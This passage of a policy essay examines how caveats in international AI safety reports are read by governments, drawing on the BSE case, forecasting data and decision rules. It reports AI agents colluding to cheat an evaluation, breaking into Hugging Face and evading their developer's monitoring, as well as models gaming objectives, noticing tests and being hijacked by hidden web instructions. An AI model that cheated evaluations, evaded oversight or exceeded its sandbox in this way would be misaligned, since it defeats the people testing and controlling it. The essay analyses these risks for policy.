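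The study makes it likely that chatbots broaden findings, but its main limitation for the AI reports is that it cannot show which half of a two-part warning they drop. It counted features such as the present tense and missing quantifiers, and "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks" already has both. A summary that kept this clause and cut the one about improvement would therefore look no broader by the study's criteria, yet it would badly mislead a minister.

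The models in the study are also now old. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on a related problem. Zyskind took 40 questions from newly accepted papers and asked models about the state of research on them. When asked to judge directly, Astra correctly recognised 98% of the questions as unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time and otherwise made the questions sound partly answered. All six leading systems had a gap between how often they recognised that questions were unstudied and how often they said so, ranging from 30 to 90 percentage points. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but had larger gaps.

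This evidence covers answers to research questions, and summaries of a long report might go better. But many caveats in the AI reports amount to "nobody has studied this properly". A chatbot that blurs such a caveat could make a minister think the evidence of danger, or of safety, is firmer than it is. The failure seems to be more in reporting than in knowledge, and it can be repaired. When Zyskind built a fixed answer from Astra's own judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, clear statements that a question was open rose from 8% to 95%.

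Some caveats may disappear before the reports' writers start work, leaving those who rely on abstracts with fewer to pass on. According to *SciZoom* (2026), words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" became 22.8% rarer in the abstracts of machine-learning papers after language models came into wide use, falling from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" hardly changed. *SciZoom* argues that this is consistent with language models removing hedges, because a change in scientific norms should also have made assertive words more common. That argument is weak, since researchers competing for places at conferences could decide to hedge less without boasting more.

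### The second half of the Southwood warning

Britain's handling of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) is the best-documented case of a government repeating the first half of a warning and dropping the second. Vets identified the disease in British cattle in 1986. In 1988 the government asked a small working party led by Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on it.

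The Southwood report, published in February 1989, judged it "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but warned in the next sentence that if this assessment was incorrect, "the implications would be extremely serious". The judgement relied heavily on a comparison with scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for some two centuries without any sign that people caught it. The working party also pointed out that because such diseases incubate for so long, it might be a decade or more before anyone could give complete reassurance. A lack of human cases during that time would be very weak evidence that BSE was harmless to people.

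Ministers and officials then cited the report as scientific authority for the safety of beef. In May 1990 a domestic cat was diagnosed with a similar disease. Cats had not been known to catch such a disease from scrapie, so the comparison with sheep began to look doubtful. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that exposure to BSE was the most likely explanation. The new form has since killed nearly 180 people in the United Kingdom.

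A public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, reported in October 2000 that people had lost sight of Southwood's warning and treated a provisional opinion as a scientific certainty. Ministers had sincerely believed that the risk was remote, and the inquiry did not accuse the government of lying. But ministers were so anxious to prevent an alarmist reaction that they set out to reassure the public, and Phillips concluded that this "campaign of reassurance was a mistake".

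The government did act. In 1989 it announced a ban on human food containing the cattle tissues most likely to carry the infection, which went further than Southwood had recommended. The ban mattered a great deal, but the government played down its importance for public health. Without the lost half of the warning, slaughterhouses and inspectors had less reason to apply the ban carefully, and the inquiry found that they had often been lax.

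Phillips also found fault with the Southwood report itself. The working party had advised manufacturers to keep certain offal out of baby food without properly explaining why adults could go on eating it, and had not made clear how much its reassurance depended on reasonable precautions. Its warning that an error would be "extremely serious" gave officials little guidance on what to do in the meantime, so a reader could leave the warning out without having to change any plans.

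The comparison with AI has limits. Southwood's reassurance gave a probability for something that might already have been happening, whereas "current systems lack the capabilities" describes the present and leaves the future open. The beef industry also gave the government a strong motive to prefer the first sentence, so the government partly misused the report and only partly misread it. There may be many other cases in which officials forgot the second half of a warning and no harm followed. Nobody holds a three-year inquiry into those cases, but we would need to count them to know how often the habit is dangerous.

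### What governments have done with the AI reports

No known government decision can be traced to a misread caveat in either AI report. The public record is mostly speeches, forewords and announcements, in which politicians tend to use the reports to support a general position and seldom mention a particular finding.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres came closest to drawing a policy from a caveat. When he presented the UN panel's report in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait." This was his own conclusion, because the panel is not allowed to make recommendations. Out of respect for the co-chairs' independence, he left the room before they took questions. According to UN News, he argued that governments and citizens lose influence over AI if it keeps progressing before countries agree on common rules. That could be true even if a catastrophe is very unlikely, so he did not need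 to misread a caveat to reach his conclusion.

He also said, "We can no longer say we did not know," a line Ressa repeated with approval. That is true of the warnings, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of the report. The panel had found that the evidence did not support confident conclusions about several questions, including AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy, so a government could honestly say it still does not know the answers to them.

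At the same briefing, a Reuters journalist said she was surprised that the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had not expressed more concern about the AI gap between countries. People who complain about caveats would expect this kind of institutional calm, but the co-chairs explained it differently. Bengio said both institutions are conservative and wait for strong evidence, which has earned them a good reputation but may not suit the speed of AI. Ressa answered that they were studying the matter, that forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by a factor of ten, and that what looked like silence was "honest uncertainty", which would mean the economists had understood the caveats.

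British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition of the Bletchley report. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and enable adoption. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, called global risk management frameworks "still immature" and pointed to significant gaps in the evidence, which he wanted governments to address "alongside innovation". Neither mentioned loss of control. That could be because the February sentence had reassured them, or equally because each had half a page to introduce the report before a summit about AI's benefits. The Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more typical of official use. It lists the Australians who took part and notes that the report recommends no specific policies.

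The United States declined to back the second edition and is not among the countries that Bengio and colleagues list as having nominated advisers, although American researchers helped to write the text and American companies reviewed it. No known public statement indicates that the caveats led the government to dismiss the danger as too speculative. A year earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which suggests that the administration had made up its mind before the second edition existed.

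A historian tracing a decision to a caveat would need the briefing note an official wrote for the minister, the passage the note was based on, and some record that the minister relied on the note. Phillips, who could call witnesses and read the government's internal papers, reported more than eleven years after Southwood. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* is less than two years old, and any notes officials wrote about it are still in their files.

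## How findings about current systems held up

Officials' notes may stay in their files for years, but anyone can compare a published finding with what happened afterwards. The comparison can show how quickly a minister who relied on the finding would have been out of date, and whether they would have been too calm or too worried, though it cannot prove that a caveat misled a particular minister.

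Three findings can be checked directly against later events: that AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, that agents could reliably do half-hour programming tasks, and that AI tools could not design a virus. These three alone would be an unfair sample, because each concerns a field where AI then advanced quickly. Findings about jobs and about AI's help to novices in biology have held up better.

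### One reassurance in three editions

The Bletchley series has reassured its readers about loss of control three times, in nearly the same words.

| Edition | Evidence up to | Finding in the executive summary | Wording in the chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | About spring 2024 | Current AI "lacks the capabilities to pose this risk", by broad consensus | The risk "appears negligible" |
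| First edition, January 2025 | 5 December 2024 | The same sentence | Existing systems "are not capable of undermining human control" |
| Second edition, February 2026 | November 2025 | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks, but they are improving" | Current systems show "early signs of relevant capabilities" |

The interim report covered GPT-4 and Claude 3, while the second edition covered very different systems, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet a minister who read each summary as it came out could have concluded that little was changing, because the threshold is so high that AI could come much closer to it without anyone having to rewrite the sentence.

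The chapters changed more than the summaries did. In the interim report, Bengio described a middle group of experts as seeing loss of control as a "low-likelihood" risk that deserved attention because of its severity. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, described the same group as seeing it as a "modest-likelihood" risk. Neither description is a poll result, so the change may reflect different experts or a different choice of adjective.

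The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2024, it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems even once it became clear that they were causing harm. From 2025, the definition required that there be no clear path to regaining control. The sentence about current AI was identical in both summaries, so a reader comparing them would not have noticed that its meaning had changed slightly.

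The 2025 chapter also came closer than the others to a forecast. Bengio wrote that AI was unlikely to develop sufficient capabilities for loss of control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule it out. The passage does not define "extremely rapid", so a minister could not tell which case applied. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote only that the timeline "remains uncertain".

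### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI did not detect it for days. *'Warning shots' for AI*, an article by 80,000 Hours, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that has considered loss of control the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

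OpenAI had meant to keep the agents' test runs separate. Instead, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel's conclusion that the agents worked together to cheat on the evaluation, a goal their developers had not assigned.

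The damage seems to have been limited. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models, datasets or software. The agents reached no customer content except five datasets, apparently connected with cybersecurity tests.

Much of this account depends on what the two companies disclosed. METR's investigation was independent but narrow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* described it in advance as a brief review of specific questions, not a full inquiry into causes. The number of agents is therefore better established than the reasons for their behaviour.

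### Whether the incident refuted the February finding

Taken literally, the February finding still holds, because its cut-off was November 2025 and it doesn't cover the agents that OpenAI was training and testing the following summer. A more useful question is whether the sentence would still have been true if "current" had meant July 2026, and the answer depends on the definition of loss of control.

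For some days the agents acted without anyone directing them, and OpenAI did not know about the attack. But people were still able to stop them. The incident was therefore not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, which requires that there be no clear way to regain control, so the sentence would still have been true.

The definition used by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI had tried to constrain these agents and failed with hundreds of them at once. One incident is limited evidence about what people can do "reliably", but the panel found failures in several safeguards: network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Under this definition, the incident plausibly counts, and an updated version of the February sentence would have been false.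 The panel itself is more cautious and calls the incident only a warning.

Each definition has a drawback for a minister who wants to know when to worry. If loss of control must be irreversible, an episode that people manage to end does not change the reassuring finding. The finding would change only after recovery had failed or become ruinously expensive, which is too late for a warning. The UN definition can include near misses, but it may be too broad. Bengio and colleagues describe how instructions hidden in a website can make an agent act against its user's wishes. If that counts as a failure to constrain an autonomous system, AI had met the definition before the February report appeared, and "loss of control" no longer refers only to catastrophes.

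The evidence behind the February sentence held up less well than the sentence itself. Bengio and colleagues had written that models showing worrying behaviour "typically fail in basic ways or are detected". They thought current systems could not combine several relevant capabilities over extended periods in the real world, and they found little evidence that agents would collude. Eight months after the evidence cut-off, hundreds of agents worked together for three days against a real company, and the agents' developer did not notice at first. The finding that models could not reliably copy themselves to outside computers is less affected, because the panel's summary of the incident describes no such copying.

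Bengio and colleagues had warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment, which suggests they assumed the harm would come after a company released a model. In the incident at Hugging Face, however, the harm came during the tests.

Recorded Future, a security company, partly defends the finding. It calls the incident the first known case of a model apparently carrying out a complete cyberattack independently, but notes that the techniques were mostly familiar from human attackers, and blames poor governance. The UN panel also treats neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default explanation. On this view, the agents got out because the safeguards were weak, so the incident is little evidence of whether they could escape well-run ones. This is a fair point about capabilities, but Bengio and colleagues count the deployment environment among the conditions for loss of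 control, and they warn that competition may lead companies to spend less on safeguards. A minister should therefore take little comfort from a finding about capabilities if companies neglect their safeguards.

Bengio said in September that all three conditions for loss of control "came together in a real system" that summer. His statement is compatible with the February report he chaired, although it sounds like a reversal. Capabilities come in degrees, and a system that can break into a company may still be unable to remain beyond anyone's reach. A reader who treats the three conditions as a checklist will miss that difference and conclude that the catastrophe has already begun. 80,000 Hours ran a headline saying "we are losing control of AI agents", though it also wrote that the incidents had not caused significant damage. Someone who saw only this headline and the February sentence would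 reasonably assume that one of them was wrong.

A finding from the interim report held up much less well. In May 2024, Bengio wrote that there was "not yet any substantial evidence" that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. By January 2025, Bengio reported that researchers had built AI systems able to find and exploit some software vulnerabilities on their own. With human help, these systems had also found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. A minister who read the 2024 finding and expected the lack of evidence to last for the next few years would have been wrong within eight months, well before the attack on Hugging Face.

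### From half an hour to three hours

The finding about programming tasks was more precise. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could "reliably complete some tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour". This half-hour figure is a time horizon, which measures how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) reported that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 and 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May.

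The finding was still true, since an agent that can do three-hour tasks can usually do half-hour ones, but it had become a poor guide to what agents could do. Bengio and colleagues gave the previous year's figure as under ten minutes, so the horizon had at least tripled in a year. A careful reader who expected it to triple again would have predicted 1.5 hours for the end of November 2026. AI reached that length about seven months earlier.

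The table shows how a yearly report falls behind at two speeds of progress. It starts from half an hour at the evidence cut-off and assumes the next edition will again appear in February.

| Time | Months after cut-off | Horizon if it doubles every 7 months | Horizon if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence cut-off | 0 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Publication | 2 | 37 minutes | 42 minutes |
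| Early May 2026 | 5 | 49 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| A year after the cut-off | 12 | 1 hour 38 minutes | 4 hours |
| Next edition | 14 | 2 hours | 5 hours 39 minutes |

At the faster speed, three doublings in twelve months turn 30 minutes into four hours. A reader who opened the report just before its replacement came out would be relying on a figure less than a tenth of the true one. Publishing faster would help only a little, because most of the error builds up after publication.

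The May measurement was well above both columns, but part of the difference comes from how METR measures horizons. The half-hour figure is probably for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about nine months before the May measurement. METR also revised its set of tasks after the evidence cut-off. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, up by more than half from just over two hours on the old set. If the 80% horizon rose in proportion, half an hour on the old set is about 47 minutes on the new one. Going from 47 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes takes two doublings, or one every four and a half months. That is faster than the seven months Bengio and colleagues gave as the average since 2019, but much slower than a sixfold increase since November.

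The record time horizon changes only when METR measures a stronger model, so it stays flat for a while and then jumps. Its doubling between 20 April and 8 May therefore does not mean that AI became twice as capable in eighteen days. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, has no known published horizon, so the May record is probably out of date too.

The measure also relies on tasks that mostly involve software and have results that testers can check, whereas much office work has neither feature. A three-hour horizon does not mean an agent can replace a programmer for three hours, because real projects involve unclear instructions and other people's code. A minister who applied these figures to the whole economy would be too alarmed, even if the figures were current.

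### The note about o3

The same delay was more awkward for the first edition. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before the report came out in January, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model called o3. Bengio added a Chair's note about the results near the front. In some tests of programming and scientific reasoning, o3 did better than many human experts. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought was out of reach.

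Bengio told readers to take the report's risk assessments "with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities since the report was written". He also wrote that nobody yet had evidence of o3's real-world effects, and that the available information was not enough to confirm or rule out major new risks. The warning was balanced, but it left readers to work out which of the report's findings o3 had weakened.

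Marks beside several statements about the pace of progress refer readers to the note. The executive summary's entry on loss of control has no such mark, although Bengio lists loss of control among the risks to which the results were relevant. A minister who went straight to that entry would have read that current AI lacked the capabilities for it, with no sign that "current" excluded a model OpenAI had already announced.

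The note held up well. It suggested that letting models use more computing power on each problem might bring further advances, and a year later Bengio and colleagues reported large gains from this technique. They also used o3 to illustrate a problem for safety testing. During evaluations, it had produced reasoning that questioned whether the task was a test, which the benchmark scores available in January 2025 could not have shown.

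### Viruses that infect bacteria

The third finding comes from outside the Bletchley series. In March 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. They found that AI tools could help design simpler biological structures, such as molecules, but that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch.

In September 2025, King and colleagues posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, a preprint (a paper that other scientists have not yet formally reviewed). They reported that AI models had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked in the laboratory.

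The preprint does not show that the Academies were wrong in March, even though the two documents seem to contradict each other. The Academies were describing the tools of early 2025, six months before the preprint. King and colleagues started from a known virus as a template, so they did not design from scratch in the strictest sense. Their viruses infect bacteria, so they are weak evidence of whether AI could design one that infects people.

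Still, a minister who remembered the finding as "AI cannot design viruses" would have been wrong by September. This would not have been careless, since few people outside biology think of viruses that infect bacteria as a separate case. A minister who saw only a headline about AI-made viruses might have made the opposite mistake and pictured a pandemic, although these viruses do not infect people and researchers study such viruses to treat bacterial infections.

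The dates also make it harder to say what counts as an "available tool". One of the models that King and colleagues adapted had been public since February 2025, a month before the Academies' report. The researchers had to train it further and test the results, so prompting the public model would not have been enough. But a March assessment of available tools would have had to anticipate that work to give a minister a good idea of what the tools could do by September.

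### Findings that held and fears that have not come true

Some warnings held up. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN panel wrote that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported. OpenAI's agents had been getting round restrictions since May, but the public did not know it yet. The panel had made no prediction, and a reader could have dismissed its sentence as the usual caution of scientists, since a guarantee is a lot to ask of any technology. Within weeks, there was a large example of agents violating instructions.

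An older warning, from May 2024, held up for more than two years. Bengio wrote that AI systems can "game" their objectives by achieving them in unintended and potentially harmful ways, and that this might become more common as systems become more capable. The evidence was thin at the time, and he noted that better training tools had made some newer systems easier to control. Agents that broke into another company while trying to cheat on a test closely fit the warning, although one case cannot show that such behavior is becoming more common.

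The interim report's reassuring finding about biology has also held, at least in part. It found no clear evidence that AI made it easier for malicious people to obtain dangerous pathogens than the internet already did. By January 2025, a general-purpose system sometimes wrote better plans for producing biological weapons than experts with internet access, and one company had raised its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium". But a plan still has to be carried out, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues again found no significant difference, though it could not exclude a considerable effect. A minister who had expected AI to make beginners competent in the laboratory by 2025 would still have been too worried.

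The clearest gap between fear and outcome was in jobs. In both 2024 and 2025, the executive summary stated that many people "could lose their current jobs", but added that many economists expected new jobs to offset some or all of the losses. By the cut-off for the second edition, studies in Denmark and the United States had found no relationship between AI and overall employment. This did not make the earlier statement false, because it said "could" and gave no date. But anyone who read it as a forecast for the next year or two expected losses that did not appear in the national figures.

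The losses researchers found were small or concentrated in a few groups. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. In another study of freelance work, demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. British firms highly exposed to AI had slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions. These effects depend on how fast employers change their practices as well as on what AI can do, which may be why the finding about overall employment has lasted longer than the ones about hacking or programming.

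## Whether stronger warnings would serve decision-makers better

Stronger warnings in the February report might have prepared ministers better for the break-in at Hugging Face. But equally strong wording in the chapter on jobs would have led them to expect losses that had not appeared in national employment figures. Stronger wording is useful only if it leads a minister to a better decision.

### When a misreading changes a decision

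Let p be the probability of a harm, L its size, r the share of it that a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure, in the same units as L. On average, the measure prevents p × L × r of harm, so it is worth taking when

p × L × r > C

Suppose a licensing scheme for advanced AI would cost $1 billion and would prevent a fifth of a harm that would cost $50 billion. With C = 1, L = 50 and r = 0.2, the scheme pays for itself if p is above 1 / (50 × 0.2), or 10%.

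A minister who takes a caveat to mean 5% expects the scheme to prevent $0.5 billion of harm and waits, while one who takes it to mean 20% expects the scheme to prevent $2 billion and acts. But some large misreadings don't change the decision. Two ministers who read the caveat as 1% and 8% would both wait, and two who read it as 15% and 60% would both act.

If the share of harm prevented stays the same, the threshold for acting rises with the cost. A measure costing a tenth as much as the scheme would have a threshold of 1%, so the ministers with estimates of 5% and 20% would both act. At five times the scheme's cost, the threshold would be 50%, and both would wait. For a given range of misreadings, the wording of a caveat therefore matters most for measures of moderate cost.

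A stronger warning raises every reader's estimate, including those that were already too high. If the true probability is 20%, a warning that persuades the first minister to act gains $1 billion on average. At 5%, the minister would be spending $1 billion to prevent an average of $0.5 billion of harm. Experts accept no existing estimate of the probability of loss of control, so a report's writers cannot know whether a stronger warning would produce a gain or a loss.

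### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that a minister must adopt the scheme now or never, but ministers can often wait and learn more. If p is 12%, just above the threshold, adopting the scheme today gains $0.2 billion on average. But if a study due next year will show for certain whether the danger is real, a minister who waits for it will pay for the scheme only if it is needed. There is a 12% chance that it will be, and the scheme would then prevent $10 billion of harm at a cost of $1 billion, so waiting gains 0.12 × $9 billion, or about $1.1 billion, on average.

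Waiting is less attractive if the harm becomes harder to prevent in the meantime. If a year's delay cut r from 0.2 to 0.05, waiting would be worth only 0.12 × (2.5 − 1), or $0.18 billion, and the minister should act now. Waiting also adds no value if no study is coming. The right choice in the evidence dilemma therefore depends on whether better evidence will arrive and how much a government can still prevent once it does.

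The rule is also harder to apply when harm is irreversible. People can learn from a loss they recover from, but a permanent loss of control over AI would also take away the chance to correct later mistakes. That lost chance belongs in L but is hard to quantify. Regulations can be difficult to reverse too, since companies that hold licences may lobby to keep newcomers out. The rule also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who bears them.

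### Staying credible as governments change

One reason to write cautiously is that governments change their minds about AI faster than scientists do. Bommasani contrasts two American vice presidents. At the 2023 summit in Britain, Kamala Harris included "threats to humanity as a whole" among the risks the United States wanted to address. Two years later, JD Vance gave a speech in Paris about opportunity. A report that had adopted Harris's emphasis would have looked to Vance like an opponent's document, while one that keeps to findings can be useful to both administrations.

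Cautious wording plausibly helps keep governments involved, but this is hard to demonstrate. The United States did not back the second edition despite its restraint, and nobody knows whether a more forceful edition would have lost the support of other governments too. Cautious wording also gives governments that stay involved less to respond to.

### False alarms on icy roads

Another argument for restraint is that people stop listening after too many false alarms. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with a game in which students managed a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Each night they could pay $1,000 to salt the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting prevents the whole penalty, so r is 1 and salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above 20%.

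Most of the students received the forecast temperature and advice from a decision aid, which recommended salt at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of frost, depending on the group. Even with the correct setting, the aid gave false alarms on 29 of the 45 nights when it recommended salt. A good warning system for a costly harm will often give false alarms, so a minister cannot judge it by counting them.

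In an experiment with frost forecasts, students made worse decisions when the rate of false alarms was very high or very low. Lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect on their decisions or on how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the researchers found a moderate "cry wolf" effect and knew of no earlier controlled experiment that had found a significant one in decisions about weather.

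The result gives some support to the fear that exaggerated warnings about AI would backfire. It does not justify understatement, because the groups with the fewest false alarms also had an aid that gave no warning on nights when they should have salted. The students did best when they were told how likely frost was.

Seeing probabilities did not always help. In an earlier version of the game, salting was worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least 17%. On nights when the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. They may have thought a chance of about one in five was too small to justify paying for salt, whatever the penalty. A minister told that a catastrophe has a 5% probability could make the same mistake.

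The students in the game found out each morning whether the roads had frozen, but a warning that AI "could" escape control by 2030 can go unfulfilled for years without anyone showing that it was wrong. Readers might therefore lose patience more slowly than the students did. The authors would also have few chances to win back their trust by being visibly right.

### Costly rules and unreliable estimates

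Arvind Narayanan, one of the second edition's Senior Advisers, and Sayash Kapoor, a fellow computer scientist at Princeton, object to using p at all when the harm is human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they set out three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to rely on a tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves the third, personal judgement, which differs enormously from one forecaster to another.

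Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Forecasters' records on other questions do not help much in choosing between these estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1%. Showing from their scores that the other is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts.

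They also distrust multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss. The rule above shows why. In this table, the loss grows while C stays at 1 and r stays at 0.2.

| Loss (L) | Act if p is above | At the AI experts' 3% | At the superforecasters' 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | Wait | Wait |
| 500 | 1% | Act | Wait |
| 5,000 | 0.1% | Act | Act |

Nobody can say which row of the table is right for human extinction, so a minister could justify almost any decision by choosing a suitable value for L. Someone who counts all the people who might otherwise live in future centuries would act on almost any probability. Clearer caveats would not solve this, because they concern p and the disagreement shown in the table is mostly about L.

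Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments have to justify restrictions to the people who bear them, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A stronger warning in a consensus report would give such beliefs authority that, in their view, the evidence does not support.

A reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In terms of the rule, they think r is probably negative, and if it is, no value of p would justify acting. But their estimate of r rests on no more past cases than other people's estimates of p. They reply in a footnote that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. People who put more weight on preventing disasters may not share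 that principle.

Their own proposal mostly avoids the dispute by having governments prefer policies that would be worthwhile on balance even if the risk from AI were negligible. The other benefits of such a policy outweigh its drawbacks, so the threshold for p is zero and it makes no difference how a minister reads the caveats.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives examples of defences. Laboratories that make genetic material to order could screen their orders more carefully. Hospitals, schools and power grids could get help finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. These measures also reduce harm from human attackers. The essay is about people misusing AI, but the defences may also be relevant to autonomous systems, because the agents at Hugging Face mostly used familiar techniques.

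The same essay gives an example of a bad rule. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it to hide their communications, and it opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Courts and the executive branch eventually undid the restrictions, so the rule did harm but was not permanent. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help for a short time, but they doubt it could help for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

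### When the companies hold the evidence

The strongest objection to restraint is that the missing evidence may never emerge on its own. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments that demand a great deal of evidence before regulating AI will systematically neglect some of its risks. Casper later helped write the second edition.

Their argument is partly about who has the information. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on how its decisions had led to them. It had little reason to, because a report would have helped other researchers but embarrassed the company. When a consensus report refers to "limited evidence", the reason may sometimes be that a company has not shared the evidence it has.

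Another part of the argument concerns harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart during its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that the successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 5% chance of disaster on each launch would still complete nine in a row 63% of the time. A clean record is even weaker evidence about a danger that requires capabilities AI does not yet have.

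Casper and colleagues also draw on the history of tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action unless "reasonably positive evidence" supported it. They print his statement next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed an AI safety bill in California, and invite readers to guess which is which. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science.

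The comparison shows that a reasonable request for evidence can be used as a delaying tactic, but not that the letter was one. The evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong by 1965, while the evidence for catastrophic harm from AI was thin in 2024. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as a single camp. Still, a company or politician who opposes regulation can accurately quote a caveat such as "the evidence is insufficient", and the report's writers cannot control that.

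Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register their largest models, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. Casper and colleagues argue that limited understanding is a reason to adopt these rules, because the rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process regulation. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United Kingdom had fully adopted one, a government institute that studies AI.

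Companies might object that the paperwork is a burden, or that it will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if the reports later persuade governments to go further, it will be because of what the reports contain. The second reply is convincing, though limited. The first is weaker for small companies, and the paper does not estimate the costs.

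### Producing evidence instead of waiting for it

Casper and colleagues were partly responding to a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted "highly committal" policies to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues called the article's proposals unworkably vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to industry. All 17 wrote a paper in *Science* with three others in 2025, which largely answers the charge of delay.

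In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explains the central idea that policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of good evidence does not paralyse governments. The article recommends that companies be more open about how they reduce risks, and that they have incentives to let outsiders test models before release and to publish how much time and access the testers had. It also recommends legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Bommasani acknowledges that people have used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

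This approach has broad support, and people who would put very different values of p into the rule can agree on it as a first step. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends several kinds of policy that generate evidence. It also counts systematic analysis as evidence, because the science of testing AI is too immature for governments to insist on something like a clinical trial. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, call for "reducing uncertainty as a first-rate policy goal" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

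They agree less about whether outside testing should be compulsory. Bommasani speaks of incentives, whereas Casper and colleagues would allow governments to require it. The difference matters because a company with something to hide has the least reason to respond to a mild incentive. They also don't agree on what governments should do while the new evidence comes in, a period that could be important if capabilities double every few months.

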